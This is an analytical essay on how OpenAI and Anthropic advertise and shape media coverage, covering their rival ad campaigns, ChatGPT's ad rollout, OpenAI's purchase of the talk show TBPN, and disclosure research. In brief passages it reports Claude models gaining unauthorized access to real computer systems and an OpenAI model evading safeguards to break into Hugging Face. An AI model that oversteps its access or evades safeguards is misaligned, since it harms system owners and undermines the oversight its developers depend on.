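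OpenAI has advertised especially heavily in India. In April 2026 it launched seven short films for the Indian Premier League cricket season, each set in a different team's home city and showing ordinary people using ChatGPT to solve a problem. Manifest Media's *OpenAI turns everyday folks into 'superheroes', with a little help from ChatGPT* (2026) says the films present ChatGPT as an accessible tool for today rather than something futuristic. A later film promoted ChatGPT as an agent that can work on its own. Its hero has to correct a product launch and appear on a stage across town at the same time, so ChatGPT handles the work at the office. Open Magazine's *ChatGPT Does the Job. Abhay Verma Does the Jog* expressed unease about this idea of productivity, in which employees ask how many versions of themselves they can keep running instead of how soon they can finish.

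"The Notice", released in October 2026 for the festive season, is the most ambitious of the Indian films. A large property developer claims the ancestral house and farmland of the Kumar family, who can't find their deeds and turn to ChatGPT. The film, directed by Reema Kagti, lasts almost five minutes and leads a campaign for ChatGPT's new Hindi voices. OpenAI's own staff made it with Tiger Telly, a Mumbai creative studio, on location and with real actors. Derungs (2026), in *An ad from an AI company that's entirely human*, admired its warmth and the way it avoids becoming a product demonstration. Derungs writes about one great commercial a day, so his praise is a specialist's opinion and tells us little about Indian viewers. The film also makes a bolder claim than the dinner film did, because a family could lose its home over a plausible but wrong answer about a land title, which is much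 worse than an evening spoiled by a wrong recipe.

If a film attracts these viewers to ChatGPT's free plan or to Go, its cheapest subscription, OpenAI can now also profit by showing them other companies' ads. It introduced advertising on both plans in India in August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI is bringing ads to ChatGPT in India* (2026).

### Anthropic and the uses of a rival

Anthropic first advertised its temperament, with billboards around San Francisco in May 2025 that read "AI that you can trust" and "The one without all the drama". Many people took the second line as a reference to the 2023 boardroom fight in which OpenAI's directors briefly removed Sam Altman (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*). The location suggests that Anthropic mainly wanted to reach programmers and technology companies.

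Anthropic launched its first large brand campaign, "Keep thinking", in September 2025. It presented hard problems as worth having and Claude as a partner in working on them. At a pop-up café in New York, visitors could pick up a "thinking" cap. The campaign flattered people who think of themselves as curious. It also addressed a fear many of them have, since more than half of the respondents to Anthropic's survey that winter worried that AI would leave people unable to think without it. One YouTube commenter later called the slogan a strange choice for a technology that generally makes us think less.

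For the Super Bowl in February 2026, Mother London, the agency behind "Keep thinking", wrote four ads for Anthropic, titled "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation". Human actors play the chatbot. In one, a young man asks a trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer asks for his personal details, begins to describe a workout plan, then recommends insoles and offers a discount code. In another, a man asks a therapist how to communicate better with his mother, and she steers him toward a dating site for meeting older women. The closing line is "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Two of the four were due to run during the game, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026).

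OpenAI's commercial at the same game was about Codex, its tool for writing software, and the idea that anyone can now build things. Hardly anyone discussed it, and OpenAI's leaders spent much of that week complaining about Anthropic's commercial.

### Were the Super Bowl films honest?

OpenAI had announced on January 16 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. On February 4, when Anthropic released its films making fun of those ads, nobody had seen them yet, but OpenAI had already published rules for the ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The game took place on February 8. OpenAI began its test the next day and added details in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

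| | In Anthropic's films | OpenAI's rules, January and February 2026 | ChatGPT's ads by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | In the middle of the advice | Below the answer | Below the answer, and also on screen while ChatGPT makes an image |
| Labeling | None | Clear label, visually separate | The same promise |
| Influence on answers | The answer turns into the ad | None | None, according to OpenAI |
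| Use of the conversation | The trainer's plug follows from what the user asked | Topic of the conversation, past chats, past responses to ads | The same, plus wider context from the user's account, depending on country and settings |

The films show ads that are the opposite of what OpenAI had promised on placement, labeling and influence, so Altman had a point when he wrote on X that "we would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them". He called the films funny but "clearly dishonest", and thought it typical of Anthropic to criticize imaginary deceptive ads with a deceptive ad of its own. Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) reprinted the whole post.

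The films are closer to the truth about how the conversation is used. OpenAI's own example is that someone researching recipes may see ads for meal kits. It promises that advertisers will never see the chats, and that it won't show ads near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health or politics. But software does process what people type to choose what to sell them, and that is much of the reason the trainer scene is uncomfortable.

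Defenders of the films usually say that they are satire, and that viewers know satire exaggerates a real tendency so that people notice it. The films also never mention OpenAI, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told *Good Morning America* that the commercial wasn't about any company but her own. This is hard to believe. The line about ads coming to AI only makes sense as news if the viewer thinks of ChatGPT, because other companies had already brought ads to AI. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) points out that Microsoft put ads in its chatbot in 2023, Perplexity followed in 2024 and Google began testing them in 2025.

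Satire can still leave people with false beliefs, and a few reactions suggest that this satire did. Jess Ramos, who runs a data analytics firm, praised the film on LinkedIn for depicting what Anthropic thinks ads in ChatGPT will look like, with abrupt interruptions mid-conversation. The marketing professor Scott Galloway imagined a user who confides in ChatGPT about depression and gets a pitch for an antidepressant. *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported both comments. OpenAI had ruled out ads near conversations about mental health three weeks earlier, but even people who follow the industry for a living seem to have missed this. To measure how common such misunderstandings were, researchers could show the film to a random half of a sample and an unrelated commercial to the other half, then ask everyone where ads in ChatGPT appear and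 whether advertisers can change its answers. If more people in the first group got this wrong, the film misled them.

"Clearly dishonest" is still too strong. Anthropic's closing line about itself was true, and the company made its case seriously in *Claude is a space to think*. There it acknowledged that not all kinds of advertising are equivalent and that other companies could reasonably decide differently. It objected even to ads that appear separately from the answers, because they reward a company for keeping people in the chat longer, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. OpenAI says that it doesn't optimize for time spent. Someone who read both companies' documents would understand the disagreement well, but the television audience saw only the commercial about insoles.

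Altman's reply also had problems. He wrote that Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people, although Claude has a free version. He told readers that Plus and Pro subscribers would see no ads but left out the Go plan, whose subscribers pay $8 a month in the United States and do see them. He also called Anthropic authoritarian for blocking certain companies from its coding product and for wanting to write the rules on how people use AI. Rouch made the same charge: "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." The replies show that OpenAI's executives thought a 30-second joke could hurt them, but none of this affects whether the films were accurate.

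### What ChatGPT's ads became

The best argument in Anthropic's essay was its prediction that advertising, once a company introduces it, tends to expand as managers build it into revenue targets. Ten months is enough time for a first check of that prediction.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February, then announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March and in five more countries in May. By August 31 it was selling ads in over 40 countries to tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October 22 it was 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Campaign India's report from the ad industry's Cannes festival in June was headlined *OpenAI 'clearly in the ad business now' as it reveals future plans* (2026).

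Ad revenue is still small by OpenAI's standards. In August the company announced that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is about 8% of its total revenue for 2025, or about a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, though many of them never see an ad. OpenAI spends heavily, so it has good reason to try to increase ad revenue.

Ads have also spread within ChatGPT. On October 5, OpenAI introduced a visual ad format that appears during image generation (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) described it as advertising in the processing time between prompts. In January OpenAI had said only that it would start with ads at the bottom of answers, so the new format breaks no promise. In August it said it would look for "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. In advertising,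 a native ad resembles the material around it. If OpenAI means the word in this sense, keeping ads visibly separate from answers will become harder.

OpenAI has explained how it chooses the ads. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and uses both to look for matching ads. A language model that OpenAI trained for the purpose interprets the chat and selects candidate ads. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the system then runs an auction among advertisers. All this runs separately from the system that writes the answer, so that a fault in the ad service doesn't delay the reply.

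The separation means that ChatGPT can recommend one brand and show a competitor's ad right underneath. *Mamaearth Has Entered the Chat* (Tiwari and Singh, 2026) makes this point about an Indian cosmetics company that had started to advertise there. Such cases would be expected if OpenAI is keeping its promise, but they are weak evidence, since many would still occur if the answers were slightly biased toward advertisers. Outsiders could test for bias by asking the same shopping questions from many accounts with ads and many without, and comparing how often the answers name advertisers. This test would miss a bias that OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone.

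OpenAI reported in March that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", and in August that its measures of trust remained strong. It gave no figures with either statement.

So far, the films have been wrong about ChatGPT, because advertisers don't appear to be writing its answers. Advertising has grown about as fast as one would expect in a business that needs money, so the essay has been roughly right.

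### Can Anthropic change its mind?

In the essay, Anthropic writes that "Claude will remain ad-free." At the end of a later paragraph about free access and cheaper subscriptions, it promises to be "transparent about our reasons" if it ever needs to "revisit this approach". It isn't entirely clear whether "this approach" means the whole business model or only the pricing. If it means the business model, Anthropic has promised to explain any decision to introduce ads. Either way, staying ad-free is a policy, which the company can change.

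Forrester, a market research firm, expects Anthropic to break its pledge to keep Claude free of ads. Its analysts reason that Altman once called advertising a last resort and then changed his mind, and they see no reason why Anthropic wouldn't also attract people with an ad-free product and introduce ads later. They may be right in the long run, but Anthropic's incentives differ from OpenAI's. All of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, $16.3 billion, came from usage fees and subscriptions. If 100 million people used Claude every week and each brought in a dollar a year from ads, as ChatGPT's users do, Anthropic would earn $100 million a year from them. Because the pledge costs Anthropic so little, it isn't much evidence of high principle, but Anthropic also has little to gain at present from breaking it. That would change if it came to depend on a large number of people who use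 Claude for free.

### "There's hope in hard questions"

After the humorous ads, Anthropic released a sincere one in July 2026, "There's hope in hard questions", also by Mother London. It opens with a sharp piano note and recordings of real people asking whether AI can be trusted, who will hit the brakes if we need to, and what it means to work if AI takes almost all of the jobs. The pictures include burning buildings and racks of hard drives. About halfway through, the questions become hopeful, and people wonder whether AI could cure diseases or make them better teachers and mothers.

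Anthropic aimed the film at people who worry about AI, many of whom it had consulted beforehand. Besides the Public Record survey of Americans, Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) lists a survey of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and dozens of focus groups. In the film, Anthropic claims almost nothing about Claude. It implies that it takes people's worries seriously and so deserves more confidence than companies that don't.

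Reactions were divided. YouTube comments ranged from "profoundly beautiful" to "dystopian marketing slop", and one commenter thought the film was the greatest commercial they had ever seen. Altman, who had complained in February that an obvious satire was dishonest, wrote that he "thought this was satire", though the film was earnest. TechRadar's *'I thought it was satire'* describes the reactions as mixed, despite a headline about the film being "widely blasted". People who comment on a commercial usually love it or hate it, so the comments can't show what most viewers thought.

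Jeff Beer, who covers advertising, raised a more serious objection in Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions*. He thought it somewhat hypocritical for a company to ask who will hit the brakes while it leads everyone ahead at breakneck speed. In his view, a cheerful commercial from an AI company trivializes the dangers, and a solemn one sounds insincere. He suspected that people are angry about layoffs and data centers, which no commercial can fix. Dario Amodei has himself said that marketing cannot restore trust.

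Besides the film, Anthropic invited the public to send in questions and promised to "publicly track and report the specific actions we're taking to address those questions", and to be clear about where it might fall short. On the day it opened, the campaign's website, Anthropic's *There's hope in hard questions*, already had a link labelled "See our progress so far", which can only have led to work done before the public's questions arrived. It is unclear whether the promised tracking has appeared since then. To keep the promise, Anthropic would need to publish a dated list of what people asked, with an action or an admitted failure beside each question.

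Outside the campaign, Anthropic has admitted to failures. On July 30, three weeks after the launch, it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, and it later described changes to its security and alignment work. These disclosures are candid and bear directly on whether AI can be trusted. But the campaign promised a regular public record, which a safety announcement after an accident does not provide, and people who have seen only the film are unlikely to come across the announcement.

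### Did any of it work?

The advertising industry thinks Anthropic's Super Bowl films worked very well. In June 2026 the six-pack and mother films won the Film Grand Prix, the top prize among 1,469 entries in their category (Cannes Lions, *Final winners announced for Glass*, 2026). Stone (2026), in *Cannes Lions 2026*, was pleased that the prize had for once gone to a genuine 30-second TV commercial. The jury's president praised Anthropic for using the market leader's own announcement against it, which assumes that the films targeted that company, as Daniela Amodei had denied. He also said the films had "reshuffled the perceptions" in the AI race. A jury of advertising people can judge wit and craft, but it has no special knowledge of what the public perceives. The same festival ranked Isle of Any, the agency behind OpenAI's dinner and road-trip films, one place above Mother London among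 independent agencies.

Meltwater, a company that monitors social media, also found more positive sentiment there about Anthropic's commercials than about OpenAI's. Much of the talk about OpenAI's spot criticized the company's plan to sell ads. Some of the conversation wasn't genuine opinion. Goldman reported that someone had built a fake trade-press website to spread a story about last-minute changes to OpenAI's commercial.

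Forrester concluded that Anthropic had misjudged consumers, but for a company with so few users, the campaign could be a great success without persuading most consumers. In Forrester's poll from February 6 to 9, 83% of 409 people who use AI to answer questions said they would keep using free versions that carried ads, and 6% said they would switch to a paid plan. The respondents came from Forrester's own online panel, and what people say they will do is a poor guide to what they do. Even if the 83% figure is right, Anthropic didn't need most of ChatGPT's users to leave. Altman boasted in his post that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than Americans used Claude at all. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users at the time, so 1% of them would be more than 8 million people.

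The number of people using Claude each day rose 11% after the game, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Gemini, according to an analysis by the bank BNP Paribas that CNBC reported. This is the most direct evidence that the films worked. But Claude started with far fewer users than ChatGPT, so ChatGPT probably gained more people.

A rise after a campaign may have other causes. Anthropic released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the week before the game. Altman's long post also gave the films a lot of free publicity, which Galloway considered a serious mistake for a market leader. OpenAI's Codex app is an even clearer example. On February 4, four days before the Codex commercial ran, Altman announced that people had downloaded the new app 500,000 times since Monday. Anyone who compared downloads before and after the game would have credited the commercial with growth that was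 already under way.

Surveys of reputation have the same problem over longer periods. The ratings that put Anthropic 15th in the Axios Harris ranking began five days after the Super Bowl, so the films may have raised them, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon peaked during the same weeks. The films can't explain why Anthropic was on the list at all, because Harris had asked people in December to name companies. Morning Consult's tracking doesn't clearly show a large effect on trust from the films either. Anthropic's net trust rose only slightly in the year to April 2026, and by less than that of Google's Gemini, which played no part in the quarrel.

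The cleanest way to measure a commercial's effect is to show it in some places, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. Nobody can do that with a national Super Bowl broadcast, so economists have compared the two teams' home cities with other cities instead. Far more people watch the game in the home cities, and companies usually buy their airtime before anyone knows which teams will play. Using this method, Stephens-Davidowitz, Varian and Smith found in *Super Returns to Super Bowl Ads?* (2017) that advertising a film during the game raised ticket sales more in the home cities, by enough to more than pay for the commercials.

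In 2026 the home cities were Seattle and Boston. Here is how the calculation would go, with invented numbers. Suppose that 60% of people there watched, against 45% in the rest of the country, and that the number of Claude users rose 13% in the home cities and 11% elsewhere. Then 15 extra points of viewing went with 2 extra points of growth:

2 ÷ 15 = 0.13 points of growth for each point of viewing

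0.13 × 45 = about 6 points of growth from the commercial in the rest of the country

The commercial would account for about 6 of the 11 points there, and everything that reached all cities equally, including the new model and Altman's post, would account for the other 5.

The method works only if Claude would have grown at the same rate everywhere without the commercial, which is doubtful here. Seattle and Boston have many programmers, who would have been especially keen to try Opus 4.6. An analyst could correct for this by checking how much faster Claude grew in those two cities after earlier models came out, when there was no commercial. Anthropic presumably knows roughly where its new users live, so it could do this itself. Outsiders would need Anthropic to publish the numbers by city.

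## Which media do the companies use, fund or own?

To say more than fits in a half-minute commercial, the companies use interviews, podcasts, their executives' essays and posts, and in-house research institutes. They also pay news publishers and influencers and give documentary makers access. The companies or their leaders fund political groups that run ads. In April 2026 OpenAI bought a daily talk show. The table shows the usual practice for each of these, though there are many exceptions.

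| Route | Who controls the questions | Who checks the facts | What the audience learns about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| News interview | The reporter, if the company agrees to talk | Reporter and editors | The outlet's owners and deals, if it mentions them |
| Long podcast | The host, who needs the guest to come | Often nobody before release | Sponsors; less often the host's investments |
| Essay or post on X | The executive | The company's staff, if anyone | The author's employer |
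| Company institute | The company | Its own researchers, and outsiders if it shares data | The company's name |
| Company-owned show | Hosts the company pays | The hosts and their staff | The owner, if the viewer happens to know |
| Publisher with a content deal | Journalists | Editors | A line of disclosure in some articles |
| Paid influencer | The influencer, following the company's brief | Often only the company | A label that the law requires but many leave out |
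| Documentary with company access | The director, within the access granted | The production team | Credits, but rarely the terms of access |
| Political ad | The group that pays | The group's lawyers | The group's name, but not all its donors |

### Interviews and podcasts

Reporters can ask what they like, but the company decides whether to give an interview and can try to interrupt it. James (2026) reported that an OpenAI publicist interrupted a podcast interview as the host asked Sam Altman about a woman who killed herself after talking to ChatGPT (*OpenAI Publicist Interrupts Sam Altman Question On Suicide*). The interruption made the news because the host didn't work for OpenAI. Listeners would not have noticed if a publicist and a friendly host had agreed beforehand to avoid the subject.

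Many of the hosts who interview AI executives work in the technology business. On October 29, 2026, Altman spent 53 minutes on Cheeky Pint, a podcast on which John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, talks to guests over a beer. Stripe had worked with OpenAI on shopping inside ChatGPT. Collison begins the episode, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, by asking why it took so long to find the serious flaws that OpenAI's models had just uncovered in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. It's a good question that a television interviewer would probably have skipped, and Altman had time to answer it properly.

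Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* is much more critical of such shows. It describes podcasts, made by and for AI insiders, that treated energy use and regulation as side issues. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a public warning, the four venture capitalists who host *All-In* discussed whether he was part of a "psyop", a covert operation to manipulate opinion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has committed billions of dollars to AI startups, produces its own show. The article also criticizes Dwarkesh Patel, who has more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers, for caring more about the technical details of an AI security incident than about the public alarm. That criticism seems less fair, since his specialist listeners come for technical detail and can judge it.

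Other podcasts invite different guests. In October the journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose started *Machine Gods* with the US public broadcaster NPR, and their guests on the second episode were two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired (*Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026)). Journalists have conflicts of interest too. On their previous podcast, *Hard Fork*, Newton and Roose regularly disclosed that the New York Times, which published it, was suing OpenAI, and that Newton's partner worked at Anthropic.

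### Speaking without an interviewer

Dario Amodei publishes essays of more than 10,000 words on his own website, such as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), about what AI could do for medicine and poverty. Sam Altman has a blog and posts often on X. Anthropic has an in-house think tank and a team that studies AI's effects on jobs and society. In April, OpenAI issued a list of policy ideas that included a four-day work week and a public wealth fund. Financial Radars' *Anthropic, OpenAI Try to Ease Public Anxiety* (2026), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who thinks every AI company is trying to put itself "in the driver's seat" as governments write the rules.

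The companies have a reasonable case for speaking directly to the public. A news story might give two sentences to an argument that needs ten pages, and the people who can explain how a model works mostly work for the companies. Speaking directly can also inform people more accurately. Anyone who read OpenAI's rules for ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 knew more about them than several professional commentators did a month later.

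A text can omit important facts even if every sentence in it is accurate. Altman's reply to Anthropic's films left out the Go plan, which an editor or a hostile interviewer might have asked him about. Company institutes have a milder form of the same weakness. They can study data that outsiders can't get, such as millions of real chatbot conversations, but the company can decide which questions they pursue and which results they publish.

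### OpenAI buys a talk show

TBPN, the Technology Business Programming Network, began in October 2024 as a weekly podcast called *Technology Brothers* (Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026)). Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, had founded startups and had no background in journalism. In March 2025 they renamed it and began broadcasting live for three hours every weekday, in the style of a sports program, with industry gossip, friendly interviews and a giant gong they bang when a company raises money. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), an NPR report, reported about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube. The audience is small but includes founders, investors and executives. Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella and Altman had been guests.

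TBPN's hosts sympathized with OpenAI before it owned the show. When Anthropic released its Super Bowl films in February 2026, Hays called the campaign "incredibly well played and incredibly dirty" and Coogan called it "fear-mongering", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Just Dropped a Super Bowl Attack Ad on OpenAI*. They objected that the films implied ads would influence ChatGPT's answers. Fortune (2026) reported that TBPN also put up a parody website called Claude With Ads. Altman responded to the films live on TBPN, repeating his charge that they were "clearly dishonest", according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

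On April 2, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had bought the show TBPN. The announcement was a message to staff from Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, who wrote that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us" and that OpenAI had a responsibility to help create room for a constructive conversation about AI. TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, which OpenAI was "explicitly protecting as part of this agreement". The show would report to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, and its hosts would also help with OpenAI's marketing and communications outside the show.

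The news also surprised people inside OpenAI. Executives had recently told staff to give up "side quests" and focus on business customers, and according to The Information some employees thought the purchase was a late April Fools' joke.

#### What did OpenAI pay, and for what?

Neither OpenAI nor TBPN disclosed the price of the acquisition. The Financial Times put it in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", and the Columbia Journalism Review says it was more than $100 million. TBPN had expected about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025. For 2026, Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) gives a target of $15 million, while Net Influencer (2026) says the show was on track for more than $30 million. Both cite the Wall Street Journal, so the $15 million figure may be an older target.

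Suppose that the price was $200 million:

- 200 ÷ 5 = 40 times the show's 2025 ad revenue
- 200 ÷ 14 = about 14 times the cost of OpenAI's first Super Bowl commercial
- $200 million ÷ 345,000 = about $580 for each follower on X

OpenAI must have bought TBPN mainly for the hosts' skills and their standing with an audience that matters to it, because it planned to wind down the show's advertising. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) called the business "essentially just a few guys with a YouTube channel and an X account". Shontell (2026), Fortune's editor-in-chief, thought the deal could help with OpenAI's poor public image. Personal liking may also have played a part, since Altman calls TBPN his favorite tech show and invested more than a decade ago in Coogan's first company, the meal-replacement brand Soylent.

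OpenAI's purchase of TBPN doesn't make much sense as a way to reach the general public. Few people who worry about AI and jobs watch three hours of technology news in the middle of a working day, so for now OpenAI has mostly bought better access to people who already like AI. Lehane told Semafor that OpenAI would provide the resources for TBPN to reach many more people.

#### How independent can it be?

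The hosts and OpenAI's leaders have given reasons to believe in the show's independence. Altman wrote, "I don't expect them to go any easier on us". Lehane said that the commitment is written into the contract, but the contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what counts as a breach or what happens after one. The people best placed to complain about a breach now work for OpenAI. Coogan told viewers, "We can say whatever we want because we're live". A live broadcast makes it hard for OpenAI to approve each sentence in advance, but the hosts can still avoid subjects that would annoy their employer, even if nobody asks them to.

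Lehane also argued that TBPN's independence serves OpenAI's own interest, because the more people see the show as independent, "the more effective it's going to be". Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology, made a similar point to NPR, saying that audiences take an outlet less seriously if they see it as a company organ. This gives OpenAI a reason to put up with jokes and mild criticism, but that reason weakens as the stakes rise. If the hosts learned of something that could spoil a share sale, OpenAI might gain more by keeping it quiet than by protecting the show's reputation.

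Lehane's career worries critics. He handled crises for the Clinton White House, fought housing regulation for Airbnb and helped build Fairshake, a political fund of the cryptocurrency industry. Putting TBPN under him means he could pressure the hosts, but it doesn't show that he does, so the newsletter Memorandum goes too far in saying that the arrangement "tells you everything that the editorial independence assurances do not". Hays's statement in the announcement is a little more telling. He praised OpenAI's "openness to feedback" and looked forward to "moving from commentary to real impact", which isn't how a journalist would normally describe a company he covers.

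Some critics thought TBPN was uncritical even before OpenAI bought it. PPC Land called it "the tech show that never asked hard questions" in a headline, and Defector, a sports and culture site owned by its writers, treated the sale as a propaganda operation moving in-house. If they're right, the sale didn't remove much independent scrutiny, but it did change who funds the show. TBPN had several sponsors, including Google's Gemini and the financial companies Ramp and Plaid, and could have survived losing any one of them, whereas it now depends on OpenAI.

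A media executive at HubSpot, a software company that owns media brands, defended OpenAI's purchase of TBPN in Fortune (2026). The executive argued that "nobody blinks" when one media company buys another, and that technology companies deserve the same treatment if they preserve quality. Other companies have backed media before. General Electric sponsored a television drama series hosted by Ronald Reagan in the 1950s, and Microsoft helped launch the news channel MSNBC in 1996. But the main difficulty is that OpenAI is one of the biggest stories TBPN covers, which the comparison with media companies leaves out.

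#### What has TBPN done since?

The show has covered some awkward subjects. During Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, TBPN interviewed Mike Isaac, who was reporting on the trial from the courtroom. The show notes focus on the courtroom scene and Musk's legal strategy, and include nothing on the evidence about OpenAI's conduct. StationLM's *OpenAI and Anthropic Regulatory Capture Allegations*, an automated podcast index, lists a July 21 episode as discussing claims that the two companies were bending regulation to their own advantage.

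In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Covering this was a serious test for TBPN, because OpenAI owned the show. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes Hays as saying, "Anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions to the problem." The remark sounds complacent, but TBPN has always looked at the news from an investor's point of view, and Hays might well have said the same thing a year earlier, so one quotation chosen by a critic can't show that OpenAI changed the show.

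Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, tested whether a new owner changes a television station's coverage. They studied local stations that the broadcasting company Sinclair bought in 2017, comparing transcripts from before and after the purchase. They made the same comparison at other stations in the same cities to estimate what would have happened without a new owner. At the stations Sinclair bought, national politics gained about 3 percentage points of airtime, mostly at the expense of local politics, and the coverage moved to the right.

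Researchers could do the same with TBPN, since its episodes are online. They would ask people who don't know when each segment aired to rate how critical it is, then compare the change after April 2 in segments about OpenAI with the change in segments about Anthropic and Google. They could also count guests from rival companies, who Axios suspected might stop coming. If TBPN became less critical only of OpenAI, ownership would be the most likely explanation.

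### Publishers, influencers and filmmakers

OpenAI also pays news organizations. From 2023 it signed content deals with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times, News Corp, Vox Media, The Atlantic and others. The deals generally let OpenAI use the publishers' articles in its products in exchange for money, access to technology or both. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that News Corp's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to fund new local Axios newsrooms in four American cities.

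Several of the outlets that investigate OpenAI also receive its money. The deals don't give OpenAI control over reporting, and the Financial Times and Axios both covered the TBPN purchase without flattery. The greater danger is that a publisher with a shrinking income comes to depend on the payments. Some outlets disclose these ties. Vox's articles on AI have carried a note about its parent company's OpenAI deal, and one section added that the main donor to one of its funders was an early investor in Anthropic. Ownership creates similar links. Jeff Bezos owns the Washington Post, and Amazon, which he founded, is a major investor in Anthropic.

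A publisher's own enthusiasm for AI can also cause internal friction. Tani (2026), in *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic*, reported that this had happened at the magazine over "The Most Interesting Thing in AI", a podcast by its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson. When Thompson interviews people in the industry, he is in a different position from the magazine's reporters because he is responsible for its business relationships.

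AI companies also pay influencers to recommend their products. CNBC reported in February 2026 that Google and Microsoft had paid some creators several hundred thousand dollars each for partnerships lasting months. The US Federal Trade Commission expects influencers to clearly disclose any payment or gift, including a free subscription. European consumer authorities checked 576 influencers for a 2024 report and found that 97% posted commercial content, but only one in five consistently labeled it as advertising. The check covered influencers in general, so the rate for AI products may differ.

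Documentary makers need access more than money. For *The Thinking Game* (2024), the director Greg Kohs followed Google DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for about five years, and DeepMind later put the film on YouTube for free. The film shows researchers failing and arguing, but a director who wants to keep filming inside a company for years has reason to stay on good terms with it. Adam Bhala Lough couldn't get an interview with Sam Altman, so he made *Deepfaking Sam Altman* (2025), in which he talks to an AI imitation of Altman.

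### Political advertising

The people who fund AI companies have also begun to buy election ads. In the United States, a super PAC is a political fund that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates, but it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Nonprofit advocacy groups can also buy political ads, and they usually don't have to name their donors.

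In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public First Action, a nonprofit that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. An opposing group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes state-by-state regulation of AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI and many other AI companies, was another founding donor. News reports often say that OpenAI and Anthropic are fighting each other through these groups, but the Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's.

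A company is accountable for how it spends its own money. Brockman's donation was personal, and he has the same right to make one as any other citizen, so it isn't evidence of OpenAI's official policy. Voters still have good reason to want to know about it, because his fortune comes largely from OpenAI and his interests closely match the company's.

Voters are unlikely to learn from the ads who paid for them. Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, campaigned in Manhattan against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. It attacked him over immigration enforcement because he once worked for Palantir, a software company that supplies ICE. The ad gave the name "Think Big" at the end, but a voter would have to look up the group's filings to discover that AI investors had paid for it and why they might dislike Bores.

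### Does it help to tell people who paid?

Labels that mark an article as advertising only work if readers notice them, and most readers don't. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed 242 adults a news page containing an article that an advertiser had paid for, and varied the wording and position of the label. Seventeen people (7%) recognized the article as advertising. In a second experiment, they tracked readers' eyes. About 90% looked at a label in the middle of the article, 60% at a label below the article and 40% at a label above it, where publishers usually put them. In *Reducing Native Advertising Deception*, Amazeen and Wojdynski repeated the basic test with a nationally representative sample of 738 Americans, and fewer than one in ten recognized the ad.

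People who do notice that they are reading an ad tend to become more skeptical. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, readers who recognized the ad mentally argued with it more. Eisend and colleagues (2020) combined the results of 61 papers and found that disclosing sponsorship lowered both the credibility of the message and people's opinion of the brand. Political ads seem to work in a similar way. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) found that an attack ad from an unknown group persuaded people more than the same ad from a candidate, but that telling them about the group's donors reduced this advantage, so groups benefit from bland names that don't reveal their donors.

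Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some students whose advisers gained from high guesses were told about that incentive.

| | Average advice | Average guess |
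|---|---|---|
| Adviser paid for accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
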